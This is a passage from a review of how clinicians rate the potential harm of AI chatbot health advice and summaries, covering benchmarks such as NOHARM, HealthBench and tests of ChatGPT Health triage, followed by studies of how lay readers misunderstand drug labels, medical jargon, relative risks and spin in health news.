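| Severity | Leaving out an action rated | Recommending an action rated | Weight |
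|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Moderate | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Severe | 9 | 1 | 24 |

Ratings from 4 to 6 mean the doctors were unsure, and errors on actions with those ratings do not count as harmful. The scale, unlike those in most audits, treats a missing warning and bad advice as equally serious if the likely injury is the same. Wu and colleagues chose the weights because small changes to them barely altered the ranking of the models. The weights count a severe injury as 24 times as bad as a mild one, but nobody has measured whether that ratio is right.

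Three doctors, at least two of them specialists in the field, rated each action without seeing one another's scores. An error counted as severe only if all three called it severe. Otherwise it dropped a level, so ratings of 9, 9 and 8 made an omission moderate. This rule prevents one doctor from inflating the severe category, but it also excludes errors that two of the three considered severe.

Wu and colleagues report 95.5 per cent agreement on actions that the doctors considered appropriate or inappropriate. They counted three ratings as agreeing if the highest and lowest were no more than two points apart. By that rule, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 agree, even though one doctor considers the omission mild, one moderate and one severe. The figure is therefore good evidence that doctors agree on what should be done, but weaker evidence that they agree on how dangerous a mistake would be. Agreement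 was 84 per cent on a stricter measure, which required at least two ratings to match and the third to be within one point of them.

### NOHARM and the share of harm from omissions

The 100 basic cases in NOHARM are based on electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care doctors, rather than patients, wrote to specialists for advice. Physicians changed details to protect patients' identities. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions across ten specialties. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, and her doctor asked whether she could continue it. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed giving the next infusion slowly, with other drugs beforehand to reduce the reaction.

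Wu and colleagues compared 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 per cent for the best system to 24.6 per cent for the worst. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors.

On an earlier version of the benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 13.1 and GPT-5 made 14.5, according to PPC Land's *stanford study finds ai medical models make severe clinical errors*. These figures can't be compared directly with the newer range because they count errors rather than affected cases, and because Wu and colleagues have since revised the benchmark. The models are also more than a year old.

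The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing. This adviser had the potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, more than any model. Giving no advice can therefore harm patients too, but it is a weak baseline for judging the models, because a patient without a chatbot might phone a pharmacist or read a hospital's website instead of doing nothing.

The method accounts for part of the large share of omissions. An AI grader compared each answer with the doctors' list and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a specialist might leave to the doctor who asked. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 and 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

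Still, other tests also found more harm from omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from omissions and harm from statements, and all six scored higher for omissions. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful statements. However, AI models did the scoring, and the main judge, Claude Opus, was also one of the six models tested and had the lowest score for omissions.

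NOHARM's percentages do not apply to lay readers. If an answer omits advice on when the patient should come back, a doctor can supply it from training, but a patient may never learn that such advice exists, so the omission could be more dangerous for a patient. But patients cannot take many of the rated actions, such as ordering a scan, and their main choice is often whether to see a doctor at all. Patients also describe their illness in less detail than a doctor would, so a model would have less information.

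### Ratings of answers to patients' questions

Draelos and colleagues used questions closer to what the public asks, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?". Doctors rated an answer problematic if it fell below what a qualified specialist would write, and unsafe if any part of it could harm someone who acted on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 21.6 per cent of answers problematic and 5.0 per cent unsafe. Llama 3.1 had the most problematic answers, at 43.2 per cent, and GPT-4o had the most unsafe, at 13.5 per cent.

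The most common fault was failing to ask the patient a necessary question. For example, GPT-4o accepted that a child had swallowed a penny without checking whether it could have been a button battery, which doctors need to remove urgently. Each chatbot also left out an important fact in 18 to 22 per cent of its answers.

Only one doctor judged each answer, so the study cannot show whether another doctor would have called the same answers unsafe. It also lacks a human baseline. Draelos and colleagues expect doctors to give unsafe answers far less than 5 per cent of the time, because doctors know the patient and can read the medical record, but the study did not test this.

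The chatbots in the study by Draelos and colleagues date from late 2024. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, June 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". That label may not mean the same as "unsafe" in the earlier study, so comparing the two rates cannot show whether chatbots became more dangerous.

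In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in July 2026. They wrote or collected 150 questions about breathing problems from the patient's point of view. A panel decided in advance what each answer needed to contain and which mistakes could plausibly injure someone. Two lung specialists then rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. In the table, under-triage means advising less urgent care than the panel considered necessary.

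| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Under-triage, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, emergencies | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistent advice when asked twice | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

A third of the questions were emergencies by design, which raises the overall rates of under-triage. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of the 50 emergencies and three of the other 100 questions. If emergencies made up 2 per cent of real questions, its overall rate would be about 3.1 per cent instead of 4.7. Grok's would fall from 13.3 to about 9.3 per cent. The rates for emergencies do not depend on this mix, but each is based on only 50 questions.

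Consistency matters because a patient usually asks a question only once. Grok gave clinically inconsistent answers to about 15 per cent of questions when each was asked twice. A study that asks each question once would mistake some of these chatbots' occasional errors for fixed weaknesses, and would miss errors that appear only on the second attempt.

### HealthBench adds up good and bad points

*Does the Citation Matter?* scores the accuracy of AI Overviews with HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that converts severity into points. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), a grader marks each criterion as met or not met, including criteria that deduct points. The final score is the total points earned divided by the maximum possible.

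Adding up points can hide a dangerous statement. For example, a question might have three desirable items worth 7, 8 and 10 points, and an 8-point penalty for telling the patient to double a dose of warfarin. An answer that includes all three items and the dangerous advice earns 17 of 25 points, or 68 per cent. So does an answer that omits the 8-point item and gives no dangerous advice. The second answer is much safer for the patient, so anyone studying harm needs to see the penalties separately.

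Physicians disagreed fairly often about whether an answer met a criterion. According to *Does the Citation Matter?*, HealthBench includes 60,896 grades by physicians on criteria that many questions share. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.681, compared with about 0.5 for coin tosses. These are macro-F1 scores, which average how well two graders match on "met" and on "not met".

That figure covers only whether an answer met a criterion, so it does not show whether another physician would have deducted eight points rather than three for the same mistake.

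Draelos and colleagues rightly object that HealthBench deducts points only for the unsafe advice that its physicians thought of in advance, although the ways to give bad advice are practically endless. An open-ended check can find mistakes that aren't on a list, but it also misses some that are. In the audit of AI Overviews, a general check for false statements passed many answers that contained an error a physician had specifically listed.

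### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. According to OpenAI figures cited in *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the product between 9 and 11 January, when it ran on the GPT-5-mini model.

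The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and one that added findings such as blood results, for a total of 60 texts. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a remark such as a friend's reassurance, which produced 960 answers. Each time, the chatbot had to pick one of four dispositions, meaning what care the patient should seek and how soon. Three doctors had already used published guidelines to decide which dispositions were correct, with an agreement of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The doctors accepted only one disposition for half of the texts, and the table covers these 30.

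| Right disposition | Answers | Wrong | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 64.8% | All too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 7.0% | – |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 23.1% | – |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 51.6% | All not urgent enough |

The over-triage was mostly mild. In 83 of 128 answers, the chatbot recommended a doctor's visit, usually within weeks, for someone who could have stayed at home. It never sent any of these people to an emergency department. The under-triage was potentially much worse, because in 33 of 64 answers the chatbot told people with an emergency that they could wait a day or two.

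Those 64 answers cover only two illnesses, however. Of the 33 errors, 28 concerned a worsening asthma attack. In one explanation, the chatbot identified an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The other five errors concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In a separate test of four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 answers. Including those answers would lower the rate to 33 in 192, or 17 per cent, so the rate of missed emergencies depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers choose.

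ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a crisis line's number, but a triage score would not record whether the banner is missing. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers if the message gave only symptoms. It appeared in none of the 16 answers if the message also gave normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger. Ten of the 14 texts about suicidal thoughts never produced the banner.

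Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the 52 per cent comes from the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues had forbidden the chatbot to ask questions and required a single letter from A to D. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic versions of the same texts to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the format. These are the rates of under-triage for the same two emergencies:

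| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Ordinary prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write | Ordinary prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write | One letter only | 21% |

The prose answers were less alarming than the 50 per cent figure. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models' typical advice was to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up without insulin) at once and be seen the same day, or to go straight to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The four-level scale has no level for same-day care, and two AI judges classed this advice as "within 24–48 hours". Xiao and colleagues used a five-level scale that separates same-day care from care within 24 to 72 hours.

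A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers also disagreed with the official label for asthma, and did not think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences. The agreement of 0.90 does not settle this dispute, because it came from three members of the same research team working from the same list of guidelines. It shows that they applied a standard consistently, but other doctors may still reject that standard.

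Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not show that it is safe. In five of 16 answers, ChatGPT Health told a patient whose blood results indicated ketoacidosis to wait for an appointment. None of the six other models made this error on the basic version of the same case. Their design also cannot separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The evidence indicates that ChatGPT Health missed some emergencies in January 2026, but the headline figure of 52 per cent is a poor estimate of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

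### Scores for newer models

Deciding how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm is partly a value judgement. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* ranks models on whether they send serious cases for urgent care and recognise benign ones. A model loses 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 for escalating a benign one. To score best, it should escalate whenever the chance of serious illness is above one in eight, the point at which the expected penalties for waiting and escalating are equal. A health service with crowded emergency departments might prefer a different ratio.

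Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 73.5, on 900 cases in Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 68.5 and 71.1, and none is clearly behind Opus given the margin of error. A model that escalated every case and always named the right danger would score 42.7, so the leading models do considerably better than blanket caution. Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, scored -116.6. Fixed rules label the cases, and reviewers checked the rules on samples, so these scores reflect clinicians' judgement less directly than the ratings of Xiao and colleagues do.

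Readers cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to tell which answers are wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to state its confidence along with its advice. The chatbots reported high confidence 95.6 per cent of the time, including in all 23 cases where they under-triaged a psychiatric emergency.

### Summaries written for clinicians

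Few safety ratings deal specifically with summaries. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. Reported rates of invented content ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compares clinicians' safety ratings of AI-written and physician-written notes on a scale from 1 to 5. The notes tell the next team of clinicians about a patient who is leaving the emergency department.

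| Average rating | AI-written | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The AI notes scored somewhat lower on all three, and the gap was smallest for completeness. An average near 4 can still include a few dangerous notes among many good ones, so NOHARM's count of severe errors is more informative than a mean. These readers are also clinicians, who can examine the patient or phone the referring colleague. Someone who takes an AI-written summary home from hospital is less likely to notice that a medicine is missing from it.

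### Ratings assume that someone follows the answer

The main objection to all these ratings is that clinicians judge a text as if the reader will follow its advice. Readers might distrust the advice, misread it, or ask a relative. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a trial in which a model triaged well on its own but did much worse when members of the public supplied the information.

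Wu and colleagues had 101 American physicians write treatment plans for NOHARM cases, sometimes with access to GPT-5.4. Using the model improved their plans, but even these doctors often left out appropriate recommendations it had made. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's answers.

A severity rating therefore overstates the danger if readers ignore bad advice, and understates it if they take in the reassuring part of a safe answer and skip the warning. The prose answers about ketoacidosis are safe only for a patient who checks the readings, understands them and goes to hospital if they are high. Draelos and colleagues made a small allowance for this by letting doctors mark down an answer that put critical information at the very end, where a patient might not see it, but the doctors still had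 to guess how patients read.

Clinicians' ratings remain the quickest way to decide which errors to test on readers. Fifteen doctors assessed 888 answers, whereas testing each answer on the public would have taken hundreds of experiments. Researchers also cannot ethically let parents act on advice that might kill a baby to see how many do. Severity alone is not enough to decide which errors to study, because some errors reach far more readers than others.

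The advice about water is a good candidate because doctors rated it as potentially fatal and several chatbots gave it in answer to several questions. Researchers could show parents the answer about constipation with and without the age limit, and ask what they would give a four-month-old.

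## How lay readers misunderstand health information, whoever wrote it

Long before chatbots, researchers tested how readers understood medicine labels, doctors' phrases, drug advertisements and news stories written by people. Their results show how readers interpret a missing warning or an exaggerated benefit, though not how often AI summaries contain errors. The results also show how many readers misunderstand a correct text, which is part of the baseline for judging an AI summary.

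### Stating an instruction and counting out the pills

In 2003 and 2004, Terry Davis of Louisiana State University and her colleagues showed 395 adults at three American clinics, which served mostly low-income patients, the labels of five common medicines and asked how they would take them. Three doctors marked the answers. California Healthline's *Patient Safety* reports that 46.3 per cent of the patients misunderstood at least one label. The rate was 37.7 per cent among those with adequate literacy (reading at ninth-grade level, about age 14, or above). MDedge's *Low Literacy Limits Label Comprehension* reports a rate of 63 per cent among those with low literacy (sixth-grade level or below).

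One label read "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily". The researchers had patients count out a day's supply, with sweets in place of pills. MDedge gives the share who counted correctly:

| Literacy | Counted out four tablets |
|---|---|
| Adequate | 80% |
| Marginal | 63% |
| Low | 35% |

Many more patients could state the instruction than could carry it out. Patient Care Online's *Drug Labels Spell Trouble for Patients* reports that, of 75 patients with low literacy, 53 (70.7 per cent) stated it correctly but only 26 counted out four tablets. The most common mistake was to take two a day. Michael Wolf, one of the researchers, blamed the awkward wording rather than the patients' arithmetic. If these patients had only been asked to explain the label, about twice as many would have passed as did when they had to count out sweets.

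An article by a human journalist in Patient Care Online opens with the claim that only a third of patients "of mixed literacy" understood how to carry out the instructions on five prescriptions. That figure applies to one label and to patients with low literacy, but the article omits both conditions. Across all 395 patients, the percentages in the table imply that about two thirds counted correctly.

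A patient who misreads a label and takes two tablets a day instead of four gets the same dose as someone who trusted an AI summary with a changed number, but the patient's label was right and the mistake was the reader's. The study is more useful as a baseline. Suppose a summary shortened the instruction to "two tablets a day". It could mislead up to 80 of 100 patients with adequate literacy who would have understood the label, but at most 35 of 100 with low literacy, because the other 65 were already getting the number wrong. Such an error can therefore do more additional damage among good readers, even though poor readers make more mistakes overall. A summary that raised the dose could still make things worse for someone who had already misread the label.

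Patients also confused units. They commonly thought a child should take a tablespoon of the antibiotic amoxicillin, which is three times the correct dose of one teaspoon.

PSNet's *Literacy and misunderstanding prescription drug labels* (2011) notes that the study did not test whether misunderstanding led to medication errors. At home, a patient may have a pharmacist's explanation or years of experience taking the same tablets.

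Clearer wording seems to help, although the evidence is mixed. Davis, Wolf and colleagues (2006) found that patients at every level of literacy understood single-step instructions better than multi-step ones (*Low literacy impairs comprehension of prescription drug warning labels*). *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* describes a pilot trial in which 76 hospital patients sorted medicines into a pill box. Some patients were given labels that spelled out the timing, such as "2 tablets in the morning and 2 tablets in the evening". These labels made no significant difference overall, but they did help patients who said they found instructions hard to understand. A trial this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

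### Everyday words with a medical meaning

For *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases* (2022), Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues asked 215 adults at the 2021 Minnesota State Fair, none with medical training, what 13 medical phrases meant.

| Phrase | Intended meaning | Understood |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening results "are negative" | No cancer found | 96% |
| "Your tumor is progressing" | The cancer is getting worse | 79% |
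| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| "Neuro exam is grossly intact" | Good news | 41% |
| X-ray findings "were quite impressive" | Bad news | 21% |
| "Occult infection" | A hidden infection | 2% |

More people connected "occult infection" with a curse than knew what it meant. The percentages are not fully comparable, because some questions asked only whether the news was good or bad, which people can guess. The question about the occult infection asked for an explanation in their own words. Some of the wrong answers were "don't know", and patients who know they don't understand can ask someone. A patient who thinks positive nodes are good news has no reason to ask.

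Repeating these phrases from a record doesn't make a summary unfaithful in any of the seven ways. An AI summary that copies "nodes were positive" from a hospital record is faithful, but a reader who takes "positive" to mean good will mistake a bad result for a good one, just as if the summary had contradicted the record. A low rate of unfaithful statements therefore does not show that patients will understand their summaries.

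Replacing jargon works well if the replacement is an ordinary word. Only 11 per cent of the fairgoers understood "NPO", an abbreviation of the Latin for "nothing by mouth", while 75 per cent understood the English phrase. The quarter who did not understand the phrase might eat before an operation, and Gotlieb and colleagues suggest telling patients not to eat or drink anything. In a randomised trial, *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*, spelling out ten abbreviations in health records raised comprehension from 62 to 95 per cent. Spelling out "MI" did not help much, because many patients did not know that a myocardial infarction is a heart attack.

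Asking patients which words they understand is a poor way to decide which words to replace. According to *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon*, people misunderstand words such as "fracture" and "benign" even when they say they know them.

The fairgoers were unusually well educated, with 65 per cent holding a bachelor's degree or higher. Education made a significant difference to how well they understood only two of the phrases, so a more typical group might not have done much worse. The fairgoers were also imagining a diagnosis. Someone who has had months of cancer treatment has probably learned what positive nodes are, but someone opening their first test result in a patient portal may not have.

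### Percentages without a starting risk

A drug advertisement quoted by Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, promised that the statin Lipitor "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". It did not say half of what. Over four years, 2.8 per cent of people had a stroke without the drug and 1.5 per cent had one with it. There are two ways to express the difference:

> Absolute risk reduction = 2.8% − 1.5% = 1.3 percentage points
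>
> Relative risk reduction = (2.8 − 1.5) / 2.8 = 46%

Both the relative and absolute figures are correct, but readers can learn how much they stand to gain only from the absolute one. About 77 people would have to take Lipitor for four years to prevent one stroke (1 divided by 0.013). Even experts can make mistakes when they write about these numbers. The sentence in *The Drug Facts Box* reverses "with" and "without", so the drug appears to cause strokes.

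The starting risk matters because the same relative reduction can describe very different benefits. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* notes that a fall from 10 to 5 per cent and a fall from 2 to 1 per cent are both 50 per cent reductions. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives an example from breast screening, where a 25 per cent lower risk of dying from breast cancer means one fewer death per 1,000 women.

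A summary that reports the 25 per cent but leaves out the 1,000 women makes an error of omission. The comparison with AI is close here because the same number is missing whether a person or an AI wrote the summary. Akl, Oxman and colleagues, in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that people may see relative reductions as larger than absolute ones and are more likely to be persuaded by them. None of the comparisons in the review measured behaviour.

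Medical training does not reliably protect against this. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* reports a survey that asked family doctors to imagine being a 55-year-old woman deciding whether to take a drug. When the drug was described as lowering the risk of cardiovascular death over ten years by 50 per cent, 68 per cent of the doctors said they would take it. When it was described as raising the chance of avoiding such a death from 98 to 99 per cent, which is the same benefit, 18 per cent said they would. The first description left out the starting risk, but that may not explain the whole gap, because it also referred to dying while the second referred to staying alive.

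Giving the starting risk alongside a relative risk reduction may not be enough to help lay readers. In a randomised study, *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, people were mostly insensitive to the size of the reduction whether or not they also saw the starting risk. If that holds more widely, an AI summary that changed a 30 per cent reduction to 50 per cent might alter few decisions, though auditors would still count it as a changed number. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a changed dose, because the reader acts on the number itself.

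### The drug facts box

Schwartz, Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed the drug facts box, a one-page table that gives the percentage of people who had each outcome with and without a drug. They tested it in two randomised trials published in 2009. Participants saw advertisements with either the boxes or the usual small print. The drugs had invented names but real data. The results below come from Schwartz and Woloshin and from Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*.

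| Result | With boxes | Usual small print |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better of two heartburn drugs | 68% | 31% |
| Knew that it was "a lot more effective" | 70% | 8% |
| Knew how much a statin lowered heart attack risk | 72% | 9% |

People who never saw the numbers could not report them, and evidently guessed instead. Of those who saw the usual small print, 65 per cent overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

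An AI summary that describes what a drug is for but not how well it works makes the same omission. This comparison is weaker than the one for relative risk, though, because an advertisement is meant to sell the drug, and its slogans and pictures may have inflated the guesses. A plainly worded summary with the same omission might lead to smaller overestimates.

The boxes also differed from the small print in both content and layout, so these trials cannot separate the effects of the two. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, isolated the effect of layout by giving 2,305 people in the UK the same facts about either flu vaccines or antibiotics for ear infections, in a table or in prose. The table improved comprehension by 0.39 standard deviations, so a typical table reader scored higher than roughly 65 per cent of prose readers. The format did not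 change whether people would recommend the treatment to a relative.

This suggests that the choices in the earlier trials depended more on the missing numbers than on the layout. But the evidence is indirect. Brick and colleagues deliberately picked treatments with no clear best option, whereas one of the heartburn drugs was plainly better, so understanding the facts could change people's choices more in the heartburn comparison.

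### Exaggerated benefits in health news

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*, studied "spin", meaning text that makes a treatment look more effective or safer than the results justify. They picked 30 widely shared news stories with spin in the headline and text, and rewrote each one without it. 900 members of Inspire, an online community for patients and carers, each read one version of one story and rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

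| Research behind the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

Overstated certainty is the AI error closest to the spin in these stories, but the stories contained several other errors. Many lost a condition by applying findings too widely, for instance from animals to people, and some left out side effects. These stories closely resemble the AI summary that turned a study of raloxifene in rats into a claim about diabetes and bones, but they have little in common with the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee counted only because a verb changed tense. To remove the spin, the researchers rewrote every headline, added cautions to every story, and cut or changed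 interviews with experts in 18 of them. So a single broad sentence in an otherwise careful summary would presumably raise a reader's hopes by much less than two points.

Readers were also too hopeful about the corrected stories. The standard caution for animal and laboratory research included the fact that fewer than 1 per cent of drugs tested at that stage are approved for patients. Readers of those versions still rated the treatments 5.8 out of 10 on average. The scale is not a percentage, and some readers may have been rating how useful the drug would be if it worked. Even so, a faithful summary with a clear warning may leave many people expecting too much.

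The sample was far from typical. The researchers emailed 80,763 members to recruit 900 readers, most of them women over 50. More than half relied on health news when making decisions, so an exaggerated summary could affect them. But the researchers did not match the stories to the readers' illnesses, and the trials did not measure whether anyone would act differently.

Boutron and colleagues cite evidence about behaviour from a study of British medical records. Patients became more likely to stop taking statins after critical articles received wide press coverage, and the study's researchers calculated that this could lead to 2,000 extra cardiovascular events. Other writers have questioned that interpretation. In another case, patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, began taking lithium after promising results in animals and a small group of people. Later research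 found that lithium did not work.

Spin in health news often starts in the scientific paper. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from the paper to the news coverage. Spin appeared in the press release and news for 16 of the 17 trials whose abstracts contained it, but for only three of the 24 whose abstracts did not. A faithful AI summary of one of those 17 abstracts would mislead its readers in the same way.

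### Health literacy, hospital admission and death

*Low Health Literacy and Health Outcomes*, a review of 96 studies by Berkman, Sheridan and colleagues (2011), found that people with low health literacy broadly have worse health, as we would expect if misunderstanding a text leads to injury. It found moderate evidence that they are admitted to hospital more often (six studies) and use more emergency care (nine studies). Another six studies linked low literacy to poorer skill in taking medicines, such as identifying one's own tablets or measuring a dose. The evidence was strongest for older people, who had higher death rates if their health literacy was low.

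Low literacy may not cause all of this, because all the studies were observational and other differences between the groups could be responsible. Cognitive decline is an important one, because it makes reading harder and can itself shorten life. In one group of older Americans, the death rate was 1.52 times as high among people with inadequate health literacy, after the researchers allowed for illness, physical functioning and lifestyle. In an analysis of the same group that allowed for cognitive functioning, the figure was 1.27, so the excess was about half as large. Dean Schillinger, a doctor, raised a similar objection in an editorial about the prescription label study, writing that poor eyesight or failing memory could have explained some of the mistakes.

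Berkman and colleagues warn that statistical adjustment can also make the effect of low health literacy look too small. Many of the studies adjusted for education, which is closely tied to health literacy, and some adjusted for factors through which low literacy may cause harm. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the published estimates.

Low literacy is less strongly linked to medication error than to death. The 17 articles on adherence (keeping to a prescribed treatment) gave inconsistent results, although people with low literacy should take their medicines less reliably if they die sooner because they misread instructions. *Health literacy and urban–rural disparities*, a recent study of people with neurological conditions, did find that poor adherence rose from 17 per cent with high literacy to 26 per cent with moderate and 39 per cent with low literacy. Hospital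 admissions in the same three groups were 21, 27 and 22 per cent, although the paper's text describes a steady rise.

Non-adherence also includes people who understand the instructions but stop taking their medicine because of side effects or cost. The closest evidence on misreading itself comes from warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow safe dose range. Schillinger's editorial cites research linking patients' misunderstanding of their own warfarin labels to limited literacy and to unsafe effects of the drug on clotting, though this link is also only an association.

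Misunderstanding plausibly causes some of these admissions and deaths, but low literacy also makes it harder to book an appointment, fill in an insurance form or describe a symptom to a doctor. The studies compare readers rather than texts, so none of them matches a particular AI error, and they can't be used to estimate how much harm a bad summary does. They are useful for identifying who is more likely to be hurt, but only imperfectly, because roughly two fifths of the patients who misunderstood at least one label in the label study had adequate literacy.

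### Why the same omission harms some readers and not others

An omission does no damage if the reader already knows the missing fact. For example, the chatbot answer about constipation suggested water for a baby without giving an age limit. A parent who learned with a first child that young babies should not have water will supply the limit, but a new parent may give a young baby water. The answer's error count and severity score are the same for both parents.

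A trial by Schwartz and Woloshin comes close to measuring how many readers depend on a caveat. They gave 2,944 people information about two pairs of drugs, with or without a short explanation. In the first pair, one cholesterol drug had reduced heart attacks and the other had only lowered cholesterol. The explanation warned about such surrogate outcomes, which are test results that stand in for what patients care about. With the explanation, 71 per cent chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 59 per cent without it. The second pair was an older drug and an equally effective new one, and the explanation said that the safety of new drugs is uncertain. With it, 53 per cent chose the older drug, compared with 34 per cent without it.

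If the explanations pushed nobody towards a worse choice, the results divide every 100 readers as follows:

| Readers | Heart attacks or cholesterol | Older or newer drug |
|---|---|---|
| Chose well without the caveat | 59 | 34 |
| Chose well only with the caveat | 12 | 19 |
| Chose badly even with the caveat | 29 | 47 |

Omitting the caveat changes the decision only for the 12 or 19 readers in the middle row. Some readers in the top row had no background knowledge and chose the right drug by luck, since there were only two options. Adding the caveat to an AI summary would make it more faithful but wouldn't help readers in the bottom row. The choices were hypothetical, but this study comes closest of these to testing a single omission. The comparison with AI holds well because a summary that drops a sentence about surrogate outcomes removes the same information.

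Background knowledge helps only if it covers the missing fact. Family doctors know about age limits and overdoses, but most still accepted the drug described as halving their risk. Spin misleads cancer researchers somewhat less than patients. In an earlier trial described in *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, spin in research abstracts raised the researchers' ratings of a treatment by 0.71 points, compared with about two points for the patients who read news stories. Expertise may not fully explain the difference, because the abstracts contained less spin than the news stories and gave the trial's actual data.

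Researchers can't use a literacy score to identify the readers who depend on a caveat. Davis and her colleagues measured literacy with a list of 66 medical words, which would not show whether a parent knows about giving babies water. Researchers who test parents on the constipation answer would need to ask about that separately, before the parents read it.

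## Tests of what readers learn from AI-written summaries

Researchers can ask readers to rate how clear an AI summary was, or they can test what readers learned from it. Ratings are easier to collect, but they only measure how clear the text seemed. Someone who mistakes "your nodes are positive" for good news may still rate the sentence as perfectly clear.

In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients compared MRI reports with AI summaries of them, without knowing which were which. They rated the summaries as easier to understand, by 1.19 points for simple cases and 1.60 for complex ones. These ratings don't measure whether the patients correctly understood what the scan had found.

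A comprehension test that keeps the text on the screen measures whether readers can find and interpret a fact. Removing the text makes it a test of memory too, which matters to someone who reads a summary in the morning and takes the tablets at night. Readers can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, but answers in their own words need an expert to mark them.

### Similar ratings, better understanding of human summaries

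In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and test scores. They took 50 biomedical journal abstracts, each with a human-written plain language summary, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each. Four prompts each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), a fifth asked for all four, and a sixth set no particular goal. The readers were 150 people in the US without medical training, working through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

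Readers answered three multiple-choice questions about a study's purpose, methods and main results while they could still see the summary. They also rated the summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities and wrote down what they remembered after it disappeared.

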